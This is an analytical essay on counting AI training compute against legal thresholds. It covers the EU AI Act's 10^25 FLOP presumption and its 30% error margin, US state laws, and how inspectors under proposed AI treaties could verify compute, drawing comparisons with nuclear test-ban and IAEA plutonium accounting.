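These rules settle part of the dispute about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for which the usual formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's repeated calculations do not count, and apparently the training of the specialist models that the final model imitated does not count either. But the compute used to generate any non-public text from those specialists for the final model does count, as does the compute used to train the final model on their output. An additional 3 × 10^23 FLOP or so from these two sources would take the model over the threshold, and outsiders do not know whether they used that much.

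The exception for parent models also makes it possible to avoid the threshold. A company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it off the market, and release a smaller model trained on its outputs with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even counting the compute used to generate the training text, the smaller model might stay below 10^25 while having many of the larger one's abilities. The Commission would then have to designate it under Annex XIII for it to be classified as a model with systemic risk.

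### When to estimate, and how accurately

Providers should make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. They plan such runs and allocate chips to them well in advance, so they can usually foresee whether a model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, so the notification may be due before training starts. If the estimate is below it, the provider has to keep monitoring the model's actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of its life.

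Providers may use any method to estimate training compute. The guidelines describe the same two approaches that outsiders use, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's design. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. In a notification, providers must give their estimate to two significant figures and explain how they arrived at it.

The Commission requires an estimate that is accurate, in the provider's best judgement, within an "overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The true total should therefore lie between 0.7 and 1.3 times the estimate. If the estimate is between 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. American officials claimed similar accuracy for the cable measurements at Soviet test sites, but they gave a confidence level of 95%. The Commission gives none, so it is unclear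 how often an estimate may be off by more than 30%.

This accuracy is easier to achieve with a developer's records, because a developer can look up the chips' utilisation after the run, whereas an outsider has to guess it. In one of its examples, the Commission multiplies a language model's 370,000 hours on H100 chips by their peak speed and a utilisation of 50%, giving about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That utilisation is at the top of the usual range. If the chips had achieved 30%, the total would be 40% lower, outside the margin.

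### Three estimates near the threshold

Before a run, though, the developer has to guess too. Suppose three providers each plan to train a model on 4,000 H100s for 75 days. They expect utilisation of 31%, 37% and 47%, all within the usual range, which gives estimates of 0.8, 0.95 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To show what the 30% margin could mean, the table treats it as a 95% range with a normal distribution and assumes no other information about the total.

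| Estimate (10^25 FLOP) | Range with a 30% margin | Chance that the total is above 10^25 | Notification based on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.56 to 1.04 | 5% | Not required |
| 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.24 | 37% | Not required |
| 1.2 | 0.84 to 1.56 | 86% | Required within two weeks |

The provider with the estimate of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP can start training without notifying anyone, as long as it monitors its compute. If the total reaches 1.04 × 10^25, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of that becoming known. It is less clear whether the provider would be at fault for notifying late if its monitoring had also underestimated the total. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, but the presumption under Article 51 depends on the compute actually used. A court might accept a careful, documented estimate as a defence, or it might hold that the two weeks began when the model crossed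 the threshold.

At 0.95, the provider's estimate is also below the threshold, but a second test in the guidelines could apply. The provider may have to give notice before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. The Commission does not say whether a 37% chance is enough. Later training by the same provider counts towards the total, so a little more fine-tuning than planned would also bring the model to the threshold. A cautious provider would contact the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules and encourages informal cooperation during training.

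A provider that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, even though the error margin means the total could be as low as 0.84 × 10^25. If utilisation then turns out to be 37% and the run ends at 0.95 × 10^25, the presumption should no longer apply, but the guidelines do not describe a procedure for withdrawing a notification.

The rule is therefore simple acceptance, with the decision limit at the legal threshold and the provider doing the measuring. The 30% figure concerns the quality of the estimate and does not move the threshold, so it is neither a tolerance nor a guard band. A provider could still exploit it by choosing the lowest utilisation it can defend, but only for a time, because the real utilisation will be clear from the logs long before the run ends.

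A company that modifies someone else's model may find it harder to estimate whether it has crossed a limit. It normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP for a company that knows the figure and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one that cannot even estimate it. The modifier therefore has good reason to ask the original developer for the number.

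### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. These include several models with the largest training runs on Epoch AI's list.

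Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers, but neither set, as Mondaq describes them, was about training compute.

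In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that the Commission's requests are not findings of a breach. No public case appears to have tested the 30% margin or a disputed compute estimate.

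### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. California counts both integer and floating-point operations, and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its law covers developers that have used or intend to use that much compute, so a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is covered from the start. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely. Neither law prescribes an estimation method or an error margin, so a developer with an estimate of 0.95 × 10^26 has less guidance than its European counterpart. Neither law contains a rebuttable presumption, so a developer above the threshold cannot avoid coverage by showing that its model is weak. A state that sued for a civil penalty would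 normally have to prove that the model was over the threshold, though only to the civil standard.

### Can a regulator rely on self-reported figures?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects that existing compute rules depend on developers' own reports. No jurisdiction that Ansari examined, including the EU, has an independent technical way to confirm that the reported figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission, also discusses how hard it is to verify declared and undeclared runs.

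One reply is that the developer has the most accurate figures. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, notes that providers have to track training compute anyway, for instance to work out energy consumption. Their logs record chips, hours and tokens, while an outside estimate based on test scores can be off by a factor of five. For a model trained with between 0.8 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, only the developer's records can show whether it exceeds the threshold.

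This is a good reason to begin with the developer's figure, but it does not answer Ansari, because a developer with precise records can still lie about them. Soviet testers also had the best measurements of their own yields, but these could not settle disputes while they stayed secret. Outside estimates can reliably expose only large lies. With a factor of uncertainty of five and a 5% rate of false accusation, the decision limit would be about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If a provider claimed 0.8 × 10^25 but had really used 10^26, the outside estimate would exceed that limit almost nine times in ten. If it had used 1.1 × 10^25, the estimate would exceed the limit only about 6% of the time.

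Unlike the test-ban negotiators of the 1970s and 1980s, the European Commission can demand a provider's documents and fine it for false ones. It has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer who knows how many chips a training run used could expose a false figure without any new technology.

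The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A few specialists could check the logs of the handful of models near the threshold. Finding an undeclared training run would be much harder, because the office would first need a reason to ask for the logs.

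## Accounting for compute under a proposed treaty

The European Commission can demand a developer's records and fine it for false ones. Rival governments have no such power over each other, so proposed AI treaties would rely on inspectors in the data centres or checks built into the chips. Either way, inspectors would have to work out how much computing a set of chips could have done, subtract the work they have verified, and see whether the rest would be enough for a forbidden training run. This is difficult for a large cluster, which does so much computing that a small percentage error can be as big as the forbidden run.

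### What the drafts would forbid

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set numerical limits on training compute. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. The comparison includes two proposals that set the limits mentioned at the start, as well as *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

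| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The November 2025 draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times as much. It also forbids further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

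The draft also defines FLOP as the total number of operations in whatever format the chips used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation counts in full, so a developer cannot get under the limit by switching to shorter numbers.

The draft's articles on training limits, monitoring and disputes contain no tolerance or error band. A government must report an estimate of a run's total FLOP before the run starts, but the draft does not say how accurate the estimate must be, whereas the EU asks for accuracy within 30%. The treaty's technical body may permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but these exemptions are for particular uses, not for measurement error. Koopmanschap and Barten list the other three limits as single figures without a margin, though they were not comparing tolerances.

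The draft leaves many technical details to annexes, so negotiators could still add an error band. They would have good reason to, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. As written, that presumption would cover a run of 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Drawing up the account

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the procedure "compute accounting". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, give formulas for it. Here is the simplest version for a cluster of 100,000 chips over 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100:

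1. Declare the chips. The operator registers all 100,000, with their locations and serial numbers, and inspectors count them.
2. Compute the capacity. Over 720 hours, the cluster provides 72 million chip-hours. At peak speed, one chip-hour is 3.6 × 10^18 operations.
3. Verify the declared workloads. The operator lists what the chips did, and inspectors re-run random pieces of it on a computer that both governments trust. Suppose the verified work comes to 1.03 × 10^26 operations.
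4. Convert this work into chip-hours. Inspectors divide it by the peak speed and by the utilisation, which they take to be 40%. The result is 71.5 million chip-hours.
5. Subtract, and compare what is left with the cap. About 470,000 chip-hours remain, enough for 6.8 × 10^23 operations at the same utilisation.

The remainder is below 10^24 FLOP, so if every figure in the account is right, the cluster cannot have carried out a forbidden run that month.

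Checking the declared work is probably the easiest part. Under a strict cap, most chips would be answering users' requests with existing models. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates how much computing it would take to re-run random samples of this work for a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models. The estimate is about 0.001% of the service's daily computing, or 0.16% on pessimistic assumptions. If one record in a thousand is false, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are.

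Sampling can only test the records on the list, and a secret training run would not be on it. The only sign of such a run would be chip-hours that the declared work does not explain.

### One per cent of a large cluster

At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 chips perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

operations in 30 days. One per cent of that is 10^24, the whole limit in the November 2025 draft. The cluster could complete a forbidden run in about seven hours, or the operator could set aside 1,000 of the chips and finish in a month.

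The table gives the accounting error that would be as large as one run at the cap, for a 30-day account.

| Chips | Operations in 30 days | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 9.6% | 96% | out of reach |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.96% | 9.6% | out of reach |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 0.096% | 0.96% | 96% |

A low cap may be safer, but it is much harder to verify at a large site. The table also makes verification look easier than it is, because none of these caps has a time limit. An operator who hid only 0.1% of the 100,000-chip cluster's work each month would reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten months.

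Utilisation is the weakest figure in the account. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. Suppose an operator achieves 40% and declares all its work, but the inspectors assume 44% in case it is hiding an efficiency gain. The declared work then accounts for only 65.5 million of the 72 million chip-hours. The other 6.5 million would be enough for 10^25 operations, ten times the limit, even though the operator has hidden nothing. If the inspectors instead assume 40% and the operator secretly reaches 44%, the account balances and the inspectors miss 10^25 undeclared operations.

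The inspectors would have to know the utilisation to within 0.4 percentage points to keep this error below 10^24 operations. That is hardly realistic, since throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume the best utilisation anyone achieves in practice and help operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation. This would reduce false alarms but would give engineering knowledge to a rival. It also would not suit every operator, since a company may run its chips inefficiently for a good reason, such as giving users faster answers.

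### Operations that the chips repeat

An account can be wrong even if everyone knows exactly what the chips did. Suppose an operator declares a run at 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The operator may still be honest, because developers often repeat calculations to save memory, and the lower figure may leave out the repeats. Engineers call the count without repeats "model FLOP" and the count with repeats "hardware FLOP".

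The difference of 5 × 10^24 operations is large enough to hide five runs at the limit of the November 2025 draft. Inspectors could partly test the explanation. Repeating all the calculations of this kind adds a third to the total, as in the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it would explain 3.3 × 10^24 of the extra operations. The operator would have to account for the other 1.7 × 10^24 another way, for instance by showing that part of the run had crashed and started again.

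A treaty also has to specify whether its limit includes repeated calculations. The EU excludes them. The November 2025 draft defines FLOP by the number of operations "done", which seems to include them. With a cap of 10^25, the run in the example would be exactly at the limit by the EU's count and 50% over it if repeated calculations were included.

The distinction matters most if inspectors use electricity meters. In another method that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors measure the chips' power draw and multiply it by the number of operations per unit of energy. If *P* is the power and *e* the operations per joule, the total over a period is

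hardware operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *e*(*t*) d*t*.

They then compare this total with the declared operations, multiplied by an allowance for repeats. Without an allowance, the honest operator in the example must explain 5 × 10^24 operations. But if everyone gets an allowance of 1.5, an operator who repeats nothing can hide work equal to half of what it declares. The treaty could cap the ratio for all operators, but a strict cap would make training considerably less efficient.

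*e* also varies with the length of the numbers, the temperature, the clock speed and the wear on the chip, so one power reading may fit several kinds of work. Baker and colleagues show how an operator could exploit this. Suppose one server can do 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B with the same energy, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs B on the first server and A on the second, but declares the reverse. The power readings match the declaration, but half of the work is hidden. Inspectors could counter this by rejecting any declaration that assigns tasks to servers so inefficiently.

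Inspectors might instead try to recognise a workload from its pattern of power use over time. An operator could perhaps defeat this too by running a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the pattern the same.

### How the IAEA accounts for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have long had the same problem of scale. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. For each accounting period, the IAEA checks the balance

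material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Because of measurement error, a nuclear material balance rarely comes to exactly zero, even if nobody has taken any material. The IAEA judges the difference against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg.

Japan's Rokkasho plant has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA's standard figure for the uncertainty of a plutonium balance at such a plant is 1% of the plutonium (one standard deviation), which is 80 kg over a full year, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept a 5% false alarm rate and want a 95% chance of detecting a loss, the loss must be at least 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations, or about 263 kg.

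A run of 10^24 FLOP is 0.08% of a year's work for the 100,000-chip cluster, almost the same proportion as a significant quantity is of a year's plutonium at Rokkasho (0.1%). With the same two error rates, inspectors could detect such a run in a monthly account only if the account's standard deviation were no more than about 0.3% of the month's work.

Plutonium accounting also has an equivalent of recomputation. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its older plant at Tokai was about 206 kg short, some 3% of all the plutonium it had handled since 1977. Officials reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg by recalculating how much had gone into waste and how much had decayed.

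The IAEA therefore has plants close their accounts more often, so that each balance covers less material. A monthly balance at Rokkasho would cover about 670 kg, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. Frequent balances help detect a sudden theft, but they help much less with a slow one, because a biased instrument makes the same error every month. To supplement the balances, inspectors take their own samples, follow the levels in the tanks and check that the pipes match the approved design. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material by an unusual route. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals around the world.

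Compute is harder to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can reweigh plutonium later, but nobody can recount an operation unless someone recorded it at the time. Chips are easier, because they are separate objects that inspectors can number, count and seal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how governments could verify a register of chips mainly with methods that have close parallels in nuclear arms control. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty that capped the computing power a country owns, rather than the compute used in a training run, would need only such a register and a search for hidden clusters.

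### Chips that are not on the register

Even an exact count of declared chips leaves out undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million untraced. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit into a shipping container.

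At 40% utilisation, 10,000 hidden chips would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, 1,000 in a month and 100 in just under ten months. With a cap that low, finding hidden chips matters at least as much as accounting for declared ones. Even 10,000 chips would take about eight years to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

The November 2025 draft, like the IAEA's system, supplements accounting with other checks. It provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, whistleblower protections and up to 20 inspections of suspected sites in each country per year. If inspectors cannot be sure what a set of chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off.

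The draft also allows limits on the speed of the connections between chips, which would make exact accounts of compute less important. Training across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering users does. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A single group would need about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden run would have to occupy the same chips for that long, which is much harder to conceal than using a whole cluster for seven hours. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips, so inspectors might have to tighten the limits repeatedly.

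### Counting operations on the chip

If each chip reliably counted its own operations, inspectors would no longer have to guess how heavily the chips were used or infer the amount of computation from electricity use. The improvement would be similar to that from placing a measuring cable beside a Soviet nuclear test device, which let analysts estimate the yield without the uncertainty about how the mantle affected seismic waves.

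Ansari notes that the H100 chip already tracks its operations, memory accesses and power use. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines a chip's clock speed with a counter that shows how busy its matrix-multiplication circuits are. This gives the chip's utilisation at any numerical precision, without changes to the software. The method is meant for operators who want to know how well they are using their own chips and who, unlike a government hiding a training run, have no reason to falsify the readings. Ansari considers the existing counters the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against cheating, because chipmakers designed them for debugging and they can be accessed through the chip's firmware.

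*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sturdier design. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret key the device uses to sign its reports, so it could no longer produce valid ones. The devices could combine their counts and certify that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. They could also certify that nobody had ever trained a model above the limit on a particular set of chips.

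The cap applies to a training run, which may use thousands of chips at different times, so a total for each chip is not enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a log that adds up all the operations that could have contributed to a given result. The main loophole is data from outside the cluster. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, copies it out, and brings it back disguised as ordinary data for another run of the same size. Each log shows a total below 10^24 FLOP, but the finished model has taken 1.8 × 10^24. The log would also record the amount of outside data and a digital fingerprint of it, so inspectors could ask where it came from. These records would take only about 30 megabytes for a million sources.

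Even with on-chip metering, a treaty would have to specify whether repeated operations count toward the total, unless it limited hardware FLOP. Metering also would not account for computation on unregistered chips or older chips without meters.

The technology is not ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the sealed device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such secure mechanisms and expected them to take another two to five years. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early ones may be less secure. In April 2026 Ansari still ranked on-chip metering as the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals.

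The meters would also need calibration. Random errors of 1% in the counts from each of 100,000 chips would produce an error of only about 0.003% in the total, but a design flaw that made every chip count 1% too low would let the cluster perform an extra 10^24 operations a month unrecorded.

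## Error bands and burdens of proof for a compute cap

Earlier regimes and drafts treat measurement error in different ways, and anyone drafting a cap on training compute can choose among them.

| Case and limit | Main source of error | Size of error | Who gets the margin | Who must prove what | After a small excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 150 kt | Rock beneath the test site | Factor of 2 from afar, 1.3 on site | Tester, for one or two slight breaches a year | Accuser, to no agreed standard | Consultations on request |
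| Iran's heavy water, 130 tonnes | Almost none, as the dispute was over the rule | Stock reported to 0.1 tonne | Iran, though nobody wrote it down | Inspectors report the stock | Export of the surplus and a warning |
| Salbutamol in athletes, 1,000 ng/ml | Laboratory error, differences in metabolism | Up to 10% (one standard deviation) for the laboratory alone | Athlete, up to 1,200 ng/ml | Laboratory first, then the athlete | Nothing up to 1,200 ng/ml |
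| Diesel cars, 80 mg/km | Portable instruments | Allowance of 50% in 2016, 10% now | Carmaker | Carmaker, by passing the test | Approval, if within the allowance |
| EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | Utilisation of the chips | 30%, with no confidence level | Nobody | Provider, to rebut a presumption | Notification and extra duties |
| Draft treaty of November 2025, 10^24 FLOP | Utilisation, repeated operations, hidden chips | Not stated | Nobody | Developer, against a presumption about its purpose | Any excess is a violation |

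A compute cap would at first have a measurement error like the test ban's, the largest of the first four cases, because foreign governments would have to estimate a training run's compute from public evidence. If they could read the developer's logs, they would be closer to the position of an anti-doping laboratory.

### Two grades of evidence

Take a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the level proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Suppose outsiders can estimate a run to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, which is slightly better than Epoch AI's best label. Inspectors with the developer's records can estimate it to within a factor of 1.3. If the accuser accepts a 5% risk of false accusation for a run exactly at the cap, the decision limit is

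10^25 × F^(1.645/1.96).

This gives about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the outside estimate and 1.25 × 10^25 for the records. The table shows how often each kind of evidence would reveal a run above the cap, assuming no bias.

| True size of the run (FLOP) | Caught by outside estimate | Caught by records |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 7% | 18% |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 18% | 92% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 34% | over 99.9% |
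| 3 × 10^25 | 62% | practically always |
| 5 × 10^25 | 89% | practically always |

If outside estimates were the only evidence, a developer could use twice the permitted compute and avoid an accusation two times out of three. Neither kind of evidence would help much in detecting an excess of 10%.

Bradford and Sokkappa (1990), in *A Computer Model for Analyzing Low-Yield Threshold Test Ban Treaties*, used the same mathematics at Livermore to study treaties with limits below 150 kt. They begin with the "minimum significant violation", the smallest breach that would harm the other side's security, and calculate how accurate the monitoring has to be. If *V* is that breach, *L* is the legal limit and both error rates are 5%, the largest acceptable factor of uncertainty satisfies

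ln *F* = 1.96 × ln(*V*/*L*) / 3.29.

To catch runs at twice the cap, inspectors need compute estimates accurate to within a factor of 1.5. To catch runs at 1.5 times the cap, they need estimates accurate to within a factor of 1.27. Accuracy to within a factor of three is enough only if runs smaller than about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP don't matter.

Somebody has to decide how large an excess over the limit matters. For the test ban, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff what level of Soviet evasion would be militarily significant, according to its report *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990). A comparable figure for compute would be hard to provide and would soon be out of date, since better training methods get more capability from the same number of operations.

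Another approach is to fix the chance of detection first. *Event identification for test ban control* argues that test-ban monitoring should deter would-be violators with a probability of exposure chosen by politicians. Analysts then work out how many false alarms would result. Suppose politicians want a 90% chance of catching a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If estimates are uncertain by a factor of three, the decision limit has to drop to 0.98 × 10^25, just below the cap, and about half of all developers who stop exactly at the cap would be falsely accused. If the uncertainty is a factor of 1.3, the decision limit is 1.7 × 10^25, and only about one in 20,000 such developers would be falsely accused.

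Bradford and Sokkappa's method also lets the user assign values to the two kinds of error and find the decision limit with the best expected result. In a compute example, a run is 90% likely to be at the cap and 10% likely to be at twice the cap. If measurements are uncertain by a factor of three, an official who thinks both errors equally bad would choose a decision limit of 3.8 × 10^25, and one who thinks a missed violation is ten times worse would choose 1.35 × 10^25. If the factor is 1.3, they would choose 1.50 × 10^25 and 1.41 × 10^25. Good records would therefore remove most of their disagreement about the limit, even if they still disagreed about the danger.

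All these percentages come from a model. Bradford and Strait (1990) make the same point about the test ban in *Alternative interpretations of TTBT (Threshold Test-Ban Treaty) monitoring effectiveness*, writing that the calculations behind such figures were "never simple nor wholly uncontroversial". For compute, the weakest part of the model is the assumption of no bias.

### When pooling helps

Combining many weak estimates can give much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Suppose a developer trains several models with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each. The accuser averages the outside estimates on the logarithmic scale and lowers the decision limit as the average becomes more precise, keeping the risk of a false accusation at 5%. The last column of the table assumes that half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from a bias that all the estimates share, such as a wrong assumption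 about utilisation.

| Runs averaged | Caught if all errors are independent | Caught if half the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 69% | 45% |
| 10 | 99% | 51% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 53% |

With the shared bias, the chance of catching the developer never rises above about 54%, however many runs the accuser adds.

Seismologists had hundreds of Soviet tests to work with, but a developer may train only one or two models near the cap in a year. Bradford and Sokkappa define a violation by the number of tests as well as the yield, since a single test slightly over the limit might not matter. That definition would work poorly for a training run well over the cap, because a violator needs only one model, which it can copy and use indefinitely.

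An accuser can also combine several methods of estimating the same run. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, one method has a factor of uncertainty of 2. Two independent methods of that quality reduce it to 1.6, and three reduce it to 1.5. If one method has a factor of 3, the same calculation gives 2.2 for two methods and 1.9 for three. Using three methods instead of one would then raise the chance of catching a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP from 34% to 69%, if analysts could find three that are independent.

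The chance of at least one false accusation grows with the number of developers under suspicion. If 20 developers each stop exactly at the cap and each faces a 5% risk of false accusation, there is a 64% chance that at least one is falsely accused. Keeping the risk at 5% for the whole group means raising the decision limit for outside estimates to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would catch only 6% of runs at twice the cap. For estimates based on records, the limit rises to about 1.46 × 10^25 FLOP, which would still catch 99% of those runs.

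Calibration is a better remedy than averaging when the bias is large. Garbin (1989), in *Statistical Analysis of Yield Calibration Curves at NTS*, treated the American test site in Nevada as if it were a little-known foreign site. In an earlier study, Garbin had found that calibrating with more explosions of known yield reduced the error from a factor of about 1.7 to 1.3 at one standard deviation, or from about 2.8 to 1.7 at 95% confidence. The equivalent for compute would be a set of training runs that inspectors had metered themselves, preferably from the same developer and on similar chips. This is an inference from seismology, and the gain for compute could be smaller because training methods change.

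### Would a published band become the new limit?

The European car rules suggest that developers might plan to use the allowance. A carmaker that knew the size of the allowance could design for it, and an AI developer can plan the size of a run even more exactly. If the treaty states that nobody will be accused below 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer has a reason to plan for 1.2 × 10^25.

The Office of Technology Assessment answered a similar worry about the test ban by arguing that a violator cannot exploit random error, because it does not know in advance which way the error will fall. At a hearing, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan observed that American instruments might measure a 300 kt test as 450 kt. Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at Livermore, agreed that an evader would have to take that into account. In the compute example, when inspectors use a developer's records, a training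 run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a 39% chance of being estimated above the decision limit. If the developer does five such runs and the errors are independent, the chance that it is caught at least once is 91%.

The answer is much weaker for outside estimates of compute, because a developer creates most of the public evidence about its own run and can work out roughly what outsiders will conclude before the run starts. The developer is the only party that could exploit the error in those estimates, and it can predict much of that error. If estimates below a decision limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP had no consequences at all, that figure could well become the working limit.

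People can also misread an error band as freedom to exceed the limit. A Defense Department official told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kt might have, "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because a 300 kt test would very rarely produce so low an estimate. Opponents of a compute treaty could misuse a factor-of-three uncertainty in the same way.

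Keeping the band secret would not solve this problem. Developers would still guess at it, and each government could change its decision limit to suit its relations with the accused. Judging from the cases, the treaty should, on balance, set a single legal limit and publish the error band separately, as a rule about evidence. That rule would have to name the method and the confidence level.

The band should also shrink as measurements improve, just as the allowance for cars did. The Office of Technology Assessment proposed a similar approach for nuclear tests, starting with a threshold of about 10 kt, which existing methods could monitor well, and lowering it as a better seismic network was shown to work. A compute treaty could begin with a wide band for outside estimates and a narrow one for figures from records, and review both every year.

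It matters who conducts the review. The 1990 test-ban protocol let a joint commission change technical provisions, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted any change to an essential monitoring provision to require the Senate's consent. A similar requirement for a compute cap would protect against a quiet loosening of the error band, but a legislature could take years to approve a change that engineers needed within months.

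### "Slight" breaches and runs that can be stopped

The band just described allows for the inspectors' error. The case for giving developers a separate tolerance for their own mistakes is weaker than it was for nuclear tests. Testers could not stop an explosion when its yield turned out to be too high, but a training run lasts for weeks, so the operator can track the total compute and stop before reaching the cap.

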